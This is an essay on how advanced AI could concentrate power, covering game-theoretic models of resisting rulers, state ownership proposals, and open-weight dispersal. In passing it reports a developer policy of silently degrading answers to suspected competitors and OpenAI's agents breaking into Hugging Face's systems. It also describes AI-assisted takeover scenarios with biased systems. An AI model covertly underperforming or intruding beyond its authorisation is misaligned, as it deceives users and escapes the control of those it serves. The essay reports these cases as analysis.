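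Deudney argues that how much restraint people need depends on how much violence they can do to one another. Countries separated by mountains could once live under anarchy fairly safely, because an army took months to cross the mountains. Nuclear weapons removed that protection, so he concludes that states now need to bind one another on a global scale, chiefly through arms control. The argument extends to advanced AI, which could make rulers more dangerous both to their own people and to other countries. A country that freed its president from oversight to win an AI race would be accepting a greater risk of oppression at home in exchange for a smaller risk of domination from abroad, the two threats Deudney describes.

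One way to end the race would be to combine all frontier development in a single project. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compares such a project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and its author accepts that a single project might be inevitable or the best option. Its first objection, which is close to Pettit's, is that everyone else would live at the project's mercy, however well it treated them. An international project would be better than a national one, but it would still lack legitimacy without citizens' consent, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing quickly.

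The essay also suggests how this corruption could happen. Most people have both generous and selfish motives, and they behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad. Over time this pressure shapes what people want as well as what they do. Someone with overwhelming power no longer feels that pressure. Subordinates hide bad news, critics go quiet, and the position attracts people who want power for its own sake. The owner would also have a lasting reason to keep control, since giving power away would limit their options. This is a plausible account of how decent founders could end up running an abusive project, but the essay doesn't test it, and the author says it came from reflection and from questions put to language models.

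On this argument, several projects would be safer because they would have to compete for customers. Customers could demand good evidence that the systems had no secret loyalties, and help the other projects punish one that behaved badly. However, three projects could still collude, and the author concedes that a larger number might find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Alternatively, one project could train the best model and license it to many companies. That would spread use of the model more widely than control of it, because whoever granted the licences could also withdraw them.

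### How citizens restrain a ruler

A good design still has to withstand people who would gain by breaking it. Courts can't do much to protect it on their own, since someone has to enforce their orders. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, starts from the idea that limits on a ruler last only if the ruler has an interest in keeping them. Citizens create that interest when they can threaten to act together against any breach.

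Suppose a ruler governs farmers and merchants, and each group holds 8 units. The ruler tries to take 3 from the farmers and nothing from the merchants. Either group can resist, and loses 1 unit if it does, but the farmers keep their 3 only if both groups resist.

| | Merchants resist | Merchants stand aside |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | Farmers 7, merchants 7 | Farmers 4, merchants 8 |
| Farmers give in | Farmers 5, merchants 7 | Farmers 5, merchants 8 |

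The merchants get 8 if they stand aside and 7 if they resist, whatever the farmers do, so in a single round they stand aside. The farmers can predict this, and because resisting alone would leave them with 4 instead of 5, they give in.

The ruler succeeds by dividing the two groups, robbing only one at a time. If the ruler took 3 from both, each would have 5 after giving in and 7 after a successful joint revolt. Neither would want to revolt alone, but each would have a reason to join if it trusted the other to do the same.

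Repeated play can change the merchants' decision. Suppose they expect that if they stand aside now, the farmers will never help them and the ruler will take 3 from them in every later round. They also expect that if they join the farmers, the ruler will learn to leave both groups alone. Standing aside then saves them 1 today but loses them 3 in each later round. If the merchants value each round at a fraction *d* of the one before it, their later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is more than 1 whenever *d* is above 1/4 and reaches 27 when *d* is 0.9.

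Repetition makes an alliance possible but does not guarantee one. The ruler could rob only the farmers in every round, and the merchants would keep standing aside as long as they trusted the ruler to leave them alone. To prevent this, the two groups need to agree in advance which acts they will both treat as a breach. Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown moved against the Whigs, one of the two main political factions, with the support of the rival Tories. When James II later turned on the Tories too, the factions united to remove him, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed acts that no future monarch could commit.

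A written constitution can serve the same purpose by giving citizens a focal point, an obvious breach that they can all expect one another to act on. A cancelled election works well because everybody notices it at the same time. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that lasting constitutions provide such focal points and also lower the stakes of politics, so that the losers of an election have less reason to fight. But national constitutions usually last less than two decades.

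### What AI changes in the model

If AI lets the ruler defeat both groups together, joint resistance costs each of them 1 and achieves nothing. The farmers end up with 4 and the merchants with 7, instead of the 5 and 8 they would have had by giving in. However much either group cares about the future, resisting brings no later benefit. This could happen without any change to the constitution's text. Marletta's *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* describes this kind of collapse as a rational exit from an implicit contract, which occurs when enforcement fails and political actors no longer expect to gain by keeping the rules.

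AI could do serious damage well before it made the ruler invincible. If joint resistance succeeds with probability *q*, the farmers can expect a payoff of 4 + 3*q* from resisting, compared with 5 from giving in. Looking only at the present round, they would give in if *q* fell below 1/3, even with the merchants on their side. Surveillance could have the same effect by making resistance more dangerous. If resisting reduced the farmers' payoff by more than 3, instead of by 1, they would lose more by fighting for their property than by handing it over. AI that helped citizens to organise easily would make resistance more likely.

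The ruler in the model could be the head of a government. If an executive uses AI to cancel welfare payments only for one unpopular minority, the majority may decide that a general strike isn't worth the trouble. Courts, legislators and civil servants face a similar choice when the executive defies only one of them. Even joint resistance would fail if machines did the work that strikers and civil servants could otherwise withhold.

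A leading company could play the same role towards governments. Suppose a developer threatens to withdraw its models from a country that has passed a strict audit law. If a second country threatened to expel the company, the company might accept the law in both markets. But expelling the company would leave the second country without good AI services for a while, and if it stayed out of the dispute, it might attract the offices and data centres that the first country lost. Joint resistance would fail if no other developer had anything comparable to sell.

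For a leading state, the two groups would be weaker countries. The state could cut one off from AI chips and keep supplying the other, which would have little immediate reason to risk its own supply by helping the first. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would already be like the ruler whom nobody can resist.

Unlike real companies and countries, each group in the model has a single will and knows exactly what it would lose by resisting. Some people defend strangers' rights on principle, which helps explain why real rulers sometimes meet resistance that the single-round model would rule out. That commitment weakens as people stand to lose more by acting on it.

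### The fear of being the only one to accept limits

Actors can be trapped in an arms race even if none of them resembles Weingast's ruler. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. A state strengthens its defences because it is unsure of its neighbour's intentions. The neighbour cannot be sure that the new weapons are defensive, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both end up poorer and less safe, though neither wanted to attack.

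Advanced AI could make the dilemma worse. Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI, because a system that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in foreign ones. A state can also build up its strength in secret, since copying a model takes no factory or test site. And if the first country to automate AI research might gain a lasting lead, waiting to learn a rival's intentions could be the most dangerous choice. The United States and China are the obvious example. 80,000 Hours sees a similar risk among individuals and companies, who might try to seize power if they believed everyone else was about to. Public warnings about power grabs could make this more likely.

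A single developer or state that limits itself is in the same position as the farmers who resist alone. It falls behind while its rivals carry on. Sometimes a limit also helps the actor by making its promises more believable. A developer that submits to outside audits may win customers who distrust its competitors, and a state that allows inspections may find it easier to keep allies. These gains have to be large enough to make up for falling behind, however, and a developer can't promise its customers much if a less careful competitor might soon put it out of business.

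The usual answer is to appoint an enforcer who punishes anyone who breaks the agreement, but this brings back the design problem because the enforcer can abuse its power. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes how a country's elites have to deter the state from such abuse while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. AI companies are in much the same position. A company that wants to slow down needs the government to hold back its competitors, and a government with the power to do that can also make its own demands.

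Countries that joined a world body would face this difficulty too. de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, begin with members that have no central authority. Each can contribute to a common project at a cost of 1, and each contribution produces a benefit of *θ*, which all the members share equally. If anyone shirks, cooperation ends for good. When *δ* is the value of the next round relative to the present one, and *δθ* is less than 1, the largest group that can keep cooperating is:

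*n* = *θ*(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δθ*)

Suppose the common project is a set of limits on dangerous AI research, and each contribution produces a benefit of 1.5. If governments value the next round at 0.6 of the present one, six countries can keep to the limits without an enforcer. If the value falls to 0.5, only three can. An AI race could easily cause such a fall, because a government that expects the race to end soon has less reason to care about cooperation afterwards. In the model, everybody can see who contributes, so cooperation would be even harder if research were secret.

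A larger group would need a central authority to watch its members. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that the more members lose by leaving, the more such an authority can take from them. If a world body held the only advanced AI, a country that left would lose access to it, so the body could impose very poor terms before any country chose to leave. Under weaker rules, members can ignore the authority. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe how this happened under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States. The national government had no reliable revenue of its own, the states had incentives to shirk their obligations, and several features of the Articles made federal measures almost impossible to enforce.

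### If almost everyone would lose

One reason for optimism is that almost everyone would gain from preventing an extreme concentration of power. As 80,000 Hours points out, this includes most people who are powerful now, since they could lose everything to a rival. Billionaires, generals and senators don't usually let a competitor make them irrelevant. Because those who would gain have so many resources, their failure may seem unlikely.

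In Weingast's example, the farmers and merchants have 14 between them if both resist the ruler and 13 if both give in, yet the merchants stand aside because they would lose 1 by resisting. The farmers would gain 2 from joint resistance, so they could try paying the merchants 1.5 to join them, which would leave both groups better off. But the ruler has just taken 3 from the farmers and can offer the merchants more than 2 to stay at home, which is more than the farmers would be willing to pay. An AI company or a president with an enormous new source of wealth could make such offers to a great many people.

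Hadshar expects something like this. The returns to owners of capital could be so large that many members of the present elite would become richer and lose their motivation to resist. She also argues that people might fail to act even if nobody paid them, because existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed and AI progress could outrun them. This would undermine repeated play. The merchants help the farmers only if they expect another round in which they might need help themselves, so they would not help if one round were enough to settle who holds power.

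People might also fail to notice what was happening. Companies and officials can hide their best systems and private deals, and from outside, a permanent shift in power may look like ordinary corruption. War, unemployment or arguments over whether AI systems are sentient could distract everyone. In the kind of takeover Hadshar describes, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. The candidates compete to offer better handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Citizens would never see the obvious breach that Weingast's model requires.

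Hadshar gives reasons why coordination could fail, but they don't establish that it will. She thinks AI tools might help a large majority organise faster than ever before, though they would also help plotters. Elites would also have good reason to distrust a bribe from someone who will soon no longer need them. Hadshar raises the possibility that AI could one day enforce deals permanently, which would make such bribes more believable, but nobody knows whether this is technically possible.

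The optimistic argument is most convincing while nobody knows who will win the race. A company or government that thinks it has an even chance of losing can gain from rules that protect the losers. Once it is far ahead of its rivals, it can only lose from the same rules, and it may be able to buy off or defeat the people who want to impose them.

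## The case for state control

Supporters of state control argue that advanced AI will let its owners coerce other people, as AI executives often say themselves, and that only a public authority can hold such power legitimately. If both claims are true, private owners should not have the final say over what advanced AI does or who uses it. Socialists who distrust billionaires accept this conclusion, as do defence contractors who think companies have no right to refuse the army, though the two groups want very different things from the state.

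Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared AI to the atomic bomb, and the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks the public should take the comparison seriously. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a "sovereignty question". In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argues that only the state has power on the same scale as the companies. But he also suspects the companies of exaggerating to inflate a financial bubble. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe the best models as basically commodities, with free competitors only a few months behind. In such a market, a ministry that disliked one developer's terms could switch to another. The claim that developers could coerce a government therefore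 holds only if one developer pulls well ahead or several act together.

The claim that state control is more legitimate rests mainly on elections, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This argument only supports governments that voters can remove, and it doesn't settle which public should be in charge. Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet his plan would pay dividends only to Americans. A jointly owned international project would fit his reasoning better. His reasoning also supports sharing the wealth more clearly than sharing control. Two of his precedents, the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, show that a state can distribute the income from a resource, but they aren't precedents for deciding what AI may do.

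Even if both claims hold, the state doesn't need to own anything. Private companies build fighter jets and run nuclear power stations under public licence, and a law that let a regulator block dangerous models would also take the final say away from their owners. The case for state ownership therefore depends on what it adds to regulation. It might allow a public director to learn of a company's plans as they are made, long before a regulator would.

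### Forms of state control

Full nationalisation gives a government the most power. As owner, it could dismiss the executives, stop a training run or choose the customers. Ackerman wants the United States to nationalise without compensating the owners, although the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority for goods needed for national security. The act once also let the president requisition property, but Congress declined to renew that power in 1953. Ackerman accepts that the remaining powers may not allow outright nationalisation. He would wait for the companies to ask for a bailout, and then use the act to set contract prices so low that the state would almost be confiscating the companies.

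Schneier and Nathan Sanders would also act after a crash, but because they think the companies' work is valuable even if it never makes a profit. They want to turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight.

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half ownership of AI and robotics companies with at least $200 million in related annual sales. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical reading of the bill, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the government, which would hold them in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual payout of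 5% could give everyone in the country more than $1,000.

The new shares must match the existing mix of share classes, because founders often hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 shares with one vote each. If the government received 100 one-vote shares, it would own half the company but cast only 100 of the 290 votes. If it received 10 ten-vote shares and 90 one-vote shares, it would cast 190 of the 380 votes, or half.

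A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors to represent the fund. The directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare even when this cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders has since also proposed regulation. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes his plan for a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence, neither of which requires the government to own shares.

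OpenAI has discussed a much smaller stake, reportedly offering the government 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. The closest precedent is the chipmaker Intel, which sold the government 9.9% of its stock in 2025 without giving it a seat on the board. When TIME asked President Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A 5% stake would give the public some of the profit but very little control. It might also make the government a weaker regulator because, as Axios points out, the government would have a financial interest in whether OpenAI could release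 a model.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however much stock other people own. ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* traces these shares to the 1980s and 1990s, when Britain and other states sold off utilities and defence companies but often kept a golden share in each. The United States obtained one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Nippon Steel also gave Washington the power to stop production and jobs from moving abroad.

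In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that the US government should hold golden shares in the leading AI companies, because control matters more than revenue. AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so a government that wanted cash would have to sell stock and lose the votes attached to it. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. The government could demand new shares to replace those it sold, but Avi-Yonah warns that this could dilute the private owners completely. With a golden share, the government would keep the same veto throughout.

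Under the public-utility model, a developer could stay in private hands while a regulator set its prices and supervised its operations. Avi-Yonah cites the historian William Novak, who shows that American reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries applied this model to railways and electricity, and eventually to ice plants and milk. The regulator could stop a developer from overcharging or cutting off a ministry that depended on it.

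The Tennessee Valley Authority went further, because the government itself produced the electricity. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* how the carmaker Henry Ford bid in 1921 for government factories and a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and promised a million jobs. Congress turned him down and later created the authority to run public power in the region. A similar body for AI could own data centres and rent them to developers and universities. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would then depend less on a few cloud companies. But the authority would have no power over a company like Google that owns its hardware, unless Congress also allowed it to regulate.

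The last form is a secret national project. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that officials would soon consider an AI version of the Manhattan Project. Altman has said "it might be better" if the government built human-level AI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Secrecy would let a government hide a capability from foreign rivals and decide privately who could use it. It would also undermine the democratic argument for state control, since voters can't judge a project they don't know exists. The project would also create exclusive access, which Forethought lists among the risk factors for a coup.

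### What each holding could block

Suppose a developer has ten directors, and its board and shareholders each need more than half the votes to approve anything. A government with a 50% holding casts half the shareholder votes and appoints five directors, while one with 5% appoints none. The golden share has no ordinary votes, and its terms cover mergers, moves abroad and the release of any model that fails a public safety test. These terms are hypothetical, but the clause on moves abroad follows the US Steel deal.

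| Company's decision | 50% holding | 5% holding | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with a rival | Can block | Can block only if holders of another 45% also vote no | Can block |
| Move its research abroad | Can block if the board votes on it | Cannot block | Can block |
| Release a model that failed the test | Can block if the board votes on it | Cannot block | Can block |
| Double the price it charges a ministry | Can block if the board votes on it | Cannot block | Cannot block |
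| Refuse a police contract for mass surveillance | Cannot force it to sign | Cannot force it to sign | Cannot force it to sign |

A 50% shareholder can stop the company from acting but can't make it act, because a tied vote leaves things as they are. The government would need one more vote to force the company to sign the surveillance contract, and it might well get one. American Action Forum notes that Sanders's bill would also protect private directors from lawsuits when they side with the government's representatives, and worries that some would do so out of fear of retribution. But the fund could no longer block shareholder votes on its own once it sold a single share.

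Many important decisions would never come to a vote. For example, executives usually decide when to release a model, so public directors would need a rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. The golden share is stronger here because its terms could require the company to ask for permission, but it covers only the dangers its drafters thought of.

### The security argument

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose and moved to cut the company off. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, defended the government on democratic grounds, arguing that elected leaders rather than corporate executives should regulate the military. *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery,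 agrees with Luckey but makes a harsher argument that doesn't depend on democracy.

Thompson starts from the view that international law means little because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. He uses nuclear weapons to show how one technology can change what a state can do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei himself has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If Amodei is right about AI's importance, Thompson argues, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a power base that could rival the military, and no government would tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic must leave the final decision to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

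This argument is mainly a prediction about how states behave, and it applies to the Chinese government as much as to the American one. It gives a company a reason to be careful but can't show that the state ought to win. The journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations.

Thompson admits that current models don't rival the US military. He also reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the department from getting a model elsewhere. A company that refuses to sell limits the state only if nobody else sells anything as good, so the same refusal from a developer with a large lead would be much closer to corporate capture.

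The word "lawful" causes more trouble. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Thompson shares this worry, and observes that many supposed safeguards against surveillance were just the effort it used to take. He wants Congress to pass new laws and strengthen oversight, because he thinks relying on an unelected company executive leads to something more despotic. But until Congress acts, a company's refusal may be the only thing that stops a use no legislator considered.

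### The danger of oppression, and the replies

The main objection to state control is that it gives the means of oppression to whoever governs, because a president could replace any executive of a state-owned company who refused an abusive order. Control of the company may also pass to a very different president after the next election.

Critics on both left and right have objected to plans for state ownership or control of AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that both Trump's and Sanders's plans could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), describes the proposed government stakes in AI companies as a cut that Trump demands in return for leaving the companies alone. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial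 Intelligence* (2026), opposes central control altogether. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) shares Sanders's aims but objects that public shareholding would entangle corporate profit with the public interest.

One reply is that courts would restrain the government, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. But in his earlier essay, Ackerman describes how a determined government might get around such a ruling. He notes that courts were reluctant to intervene in national security cases during the War on Terror, and suggests that a threat to add new justices might persuade the Supreme Court to abandon the precedent. If nationalising AI required such a threat, it would give the public control of the companies but weaken a check on the president, who would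 run them.

Legislatures could provide another check. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would list candidates for the commission, the president would nominate from that list, and the Senate would confirm the nominees. No party could hold more than four of the seven seats. Four is a majority, so a party that controlled the presidency and Congress could direct the fund if its commissioners voted together. The commissioners' independence would also depend on whether the president could dismiss them. Even so, this is better than letting the president negotiate stakes alone. The second Trump administration has announced 43 deals for shares or warrants to obtain them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, and analysts say that many of these deals rest on untested legal authority.

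The most promising reply is to separate ownership from use. An independent public body could own the developer or hold its golden share, while the police and the army remained ordinary customers who needed a warrant or a vote of the legislature for sensitive uses. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also propose that national laboratories develop the models and local or regional utilities run the data centres. A president who wanted to misuse the system would then need several institutions to agree. A golden share suits this approach because it lets the state veto decisions but not give orders. An unscrupulous government could still use this veto as leverage, for example by offering to approve a merger if the company dropped its objections to surveillance.

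Separating the public owner of AI from the government only works if the owner can refuse the government. Otherwise, the president would face no more resistance than under full nationalisation. Supporters of state control are divided over this power to refuse. Luckey and Thompson want elected leaders to have the final say over military uses, so a commission that could withhold AI from the army would frustrate them almost as much as Anthropic did, even though its members would hold public office.

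## The case for many independent developers

Some writers distrust a public owner of AI as much as a private one, and would rather nobody held a dominant share. A company could not dictate terms to a ministry that had five other suppliers. A president who seized one developer would not control the rest, and a foreign power could not easily cut off a country that ran AI on its own computers. If power is spread widely enough, it matters less whether any one developer or official is trustworthy.

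### Competition, open science and defence

Adam Thierer wants to leave AI to competing firms. In his article for the R Street Institute, he treats markets as a discovery process, in which firms try rival ideas and constant churn shows which ones work. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He objects to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright ownership, because all three would let officials steer the technology. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

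Competition among AI developers protects government ministries better than it protects citizens, because a government needs only one willing seller to build a surveillance system. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of refusing such a contract. A government with only one developer to ask would probably be refused, but the chance that ten developers would all refuse is only about 11%. Competition does limit oppression in another way, because it leaves AI in the hands of people who don't work for the government.

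In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski worries more about the developers. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best systems only if a few private companies let them. In mid-2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

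He argues that safety depends on error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where outsiders can challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier. Those scientists could then check a developer's claims for a ministry that had no experts of its own. He cites the internet as a precedent, because its designers kept its protocols open although telecommunications companies had strong incentives to close them. But adopting a protocol costs little, while he says training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest developers' budgets.

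Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give users more independence than access to a laboratory would. The developer can't change a downloaded model or switch it off. A small country could keep using one after a quarrel with the country that produced it, and dissidents could use one without sending their questions to a company that answers to the police.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that dispersal won't last where attack is easier than defence. He thinks such a world would always be at risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as its protector and staying in charge permanently. His programme, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (d/acc), means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority.

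He illustrates it with an invented epidemic in 2042. Air filters slow the virus, pocket testers detect it, and medical facilities anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak. Governments don't have to impose a lockdown, so they don't gain emergency powers they might later keep.

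Other parts of the programme apply more directly to governments and foreign powers. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let people prove a fact about themselves, such as their age, without handing over the underlying records, so the state has fewer records to search. More secure software would make a rival's lead in cyber operations less useful. It is hard to find technologies that favour the defender as clearly as air filters do, because AI that finds software flaws also helps attackers.

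### How far AI has dispersed

Open-weight models now trail closed ones, which developers offer only as a service, by a few months. Epoch AI measures the lag on an index that combines many capability tests. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the first publicly available closed model that scored as well, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, bases its estimate on the length of task that AI can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field. The Kimi models below come from Moonshot AI and the GLM models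 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

| Comparison | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days | HeadTopics |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

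It isn't clear that open models are catching up overall. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. Mozilla's July 2026 report, described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, found that the gap on leading benchmarks fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 points. In cyber skills, though, AISI found that the lag had fallen from between six and ten months. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased systems, so the leaders may be further ahead than it suggests.

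Several developers are close to the front. In summer 2026 the newsletter Interconnects ranked Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 53.

Far fewer of the leaders publish their weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a summary of work by the research firm RedMonk, reports that nearly all the largest and best open-weight models come from China. Meta, which once published its leading models, kept Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Developers struggle to make money from models they give away, and several Chinese developers have support from a state fund of about $8 billion. If that support ended, countries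 that relied on their models would keep the old weights but might get no new ones. American users also face a political risk. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might bar US companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

Free weights also don't change who owns the hardware, most of which belongs to five companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 may therefore have to rent computers from Amazon or Google. It is still better off than one that depends on a closed model, because it can move the same model to another cloud company.

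### Dangerous capabilities in the wrong hands

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For example, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could use them to find flaws that were still present in users' browsers.

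Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, the company sought help from closed models. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

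The Hugging Face case shows that a defender may need a model it controls, but one case cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall. Open models' lag behind closed ones helps defenders, as long as defenders get early access to the best closed models. If a closed model can find a flaw in February and an open one can find it in June, defenders have four months to repair it. But many organisations are slow to update their software, and a shorter lag would leave them less time. Biological weapons are a harder case because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update, though building such a weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill that a model cannot supply.

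Konwinski doesn't defend openness unconditionally, so he could accept a delay before developers released the most dangerous models. The delay would barely weaken the case for many developers if it covered only a few capabilities. However, someone would have to choose those capabilities, and a leading company would have an incentive to push for a long list.

### A developer that leaves the others behind

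A lag of four months is small only if progress continues at roughly its present speed. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, so a developer four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If the leader automated its research and progressed ten times as fast, it would make 40 months' progress in the next four. That is ten doublings, so its systems could complete tasks about a thousand times as long. A rival might automate its own research four months later, but by then the leader could have used its advantage.

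The leader would have no reason to publish such a system, and its rivals' open models would be far behind. Rivals might also be unable to copy the leader's method, because automated research needs chips. Interconnects reports that Chinese developers, who publish most of the best open models, have much less computing power than American ones. Konwinski hopes that scarcity will lead independent scientists to designs that richer developers overlook. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V3 model for only $6 million, so this may happen, but a leader with thousands of automated researchers could also search for cheaper designs.

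Buterin takes seriously the related worry that advanced AI may arrive before anyone can build the defences he wants. His first answer is legal liability for users, developers, and companies that offer AI as a service. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give them a reason to secure it. But liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

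If liability proved too weak, he would favour a way to pause AI worldwide. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The bodies could withhold approval to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Each signature would cover every machine, so they could not stop one developer and spare another.

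This rule would prevent favouritism, but it would also give each body a veto over the world's industrial AI, which it could use to demand something in return for signing. Buterin's emergency measure therefore needs a central authority of the kind his programme tries to avoid, though this one could only stop AI, not direct it. A leader might also escape the pause if it had stockpiled older chips or could make its own.

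### Common rules

Dispersed actors may also fail to unite against an aggressor, because each may do better by standing aside, as the merchants do in Weingast's model. Buterin's defences would reduce the need for unity, since a country with secure networks could resist a cyberattack without waiting for its neighbours. But these defences would not help a country whose supplier had stopped selling it chips.

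Alex Chalmers, in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, argues that decentralisation works only within a framework of common rules. Some activists want to hand AI over to the communities it affects, which would run small models on shared infrastructure. He argues that these activists rarely say who belongs to a community, or what would stop an organised minority from taking over its meetings. Somebody would also have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and communities lack the money and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement.

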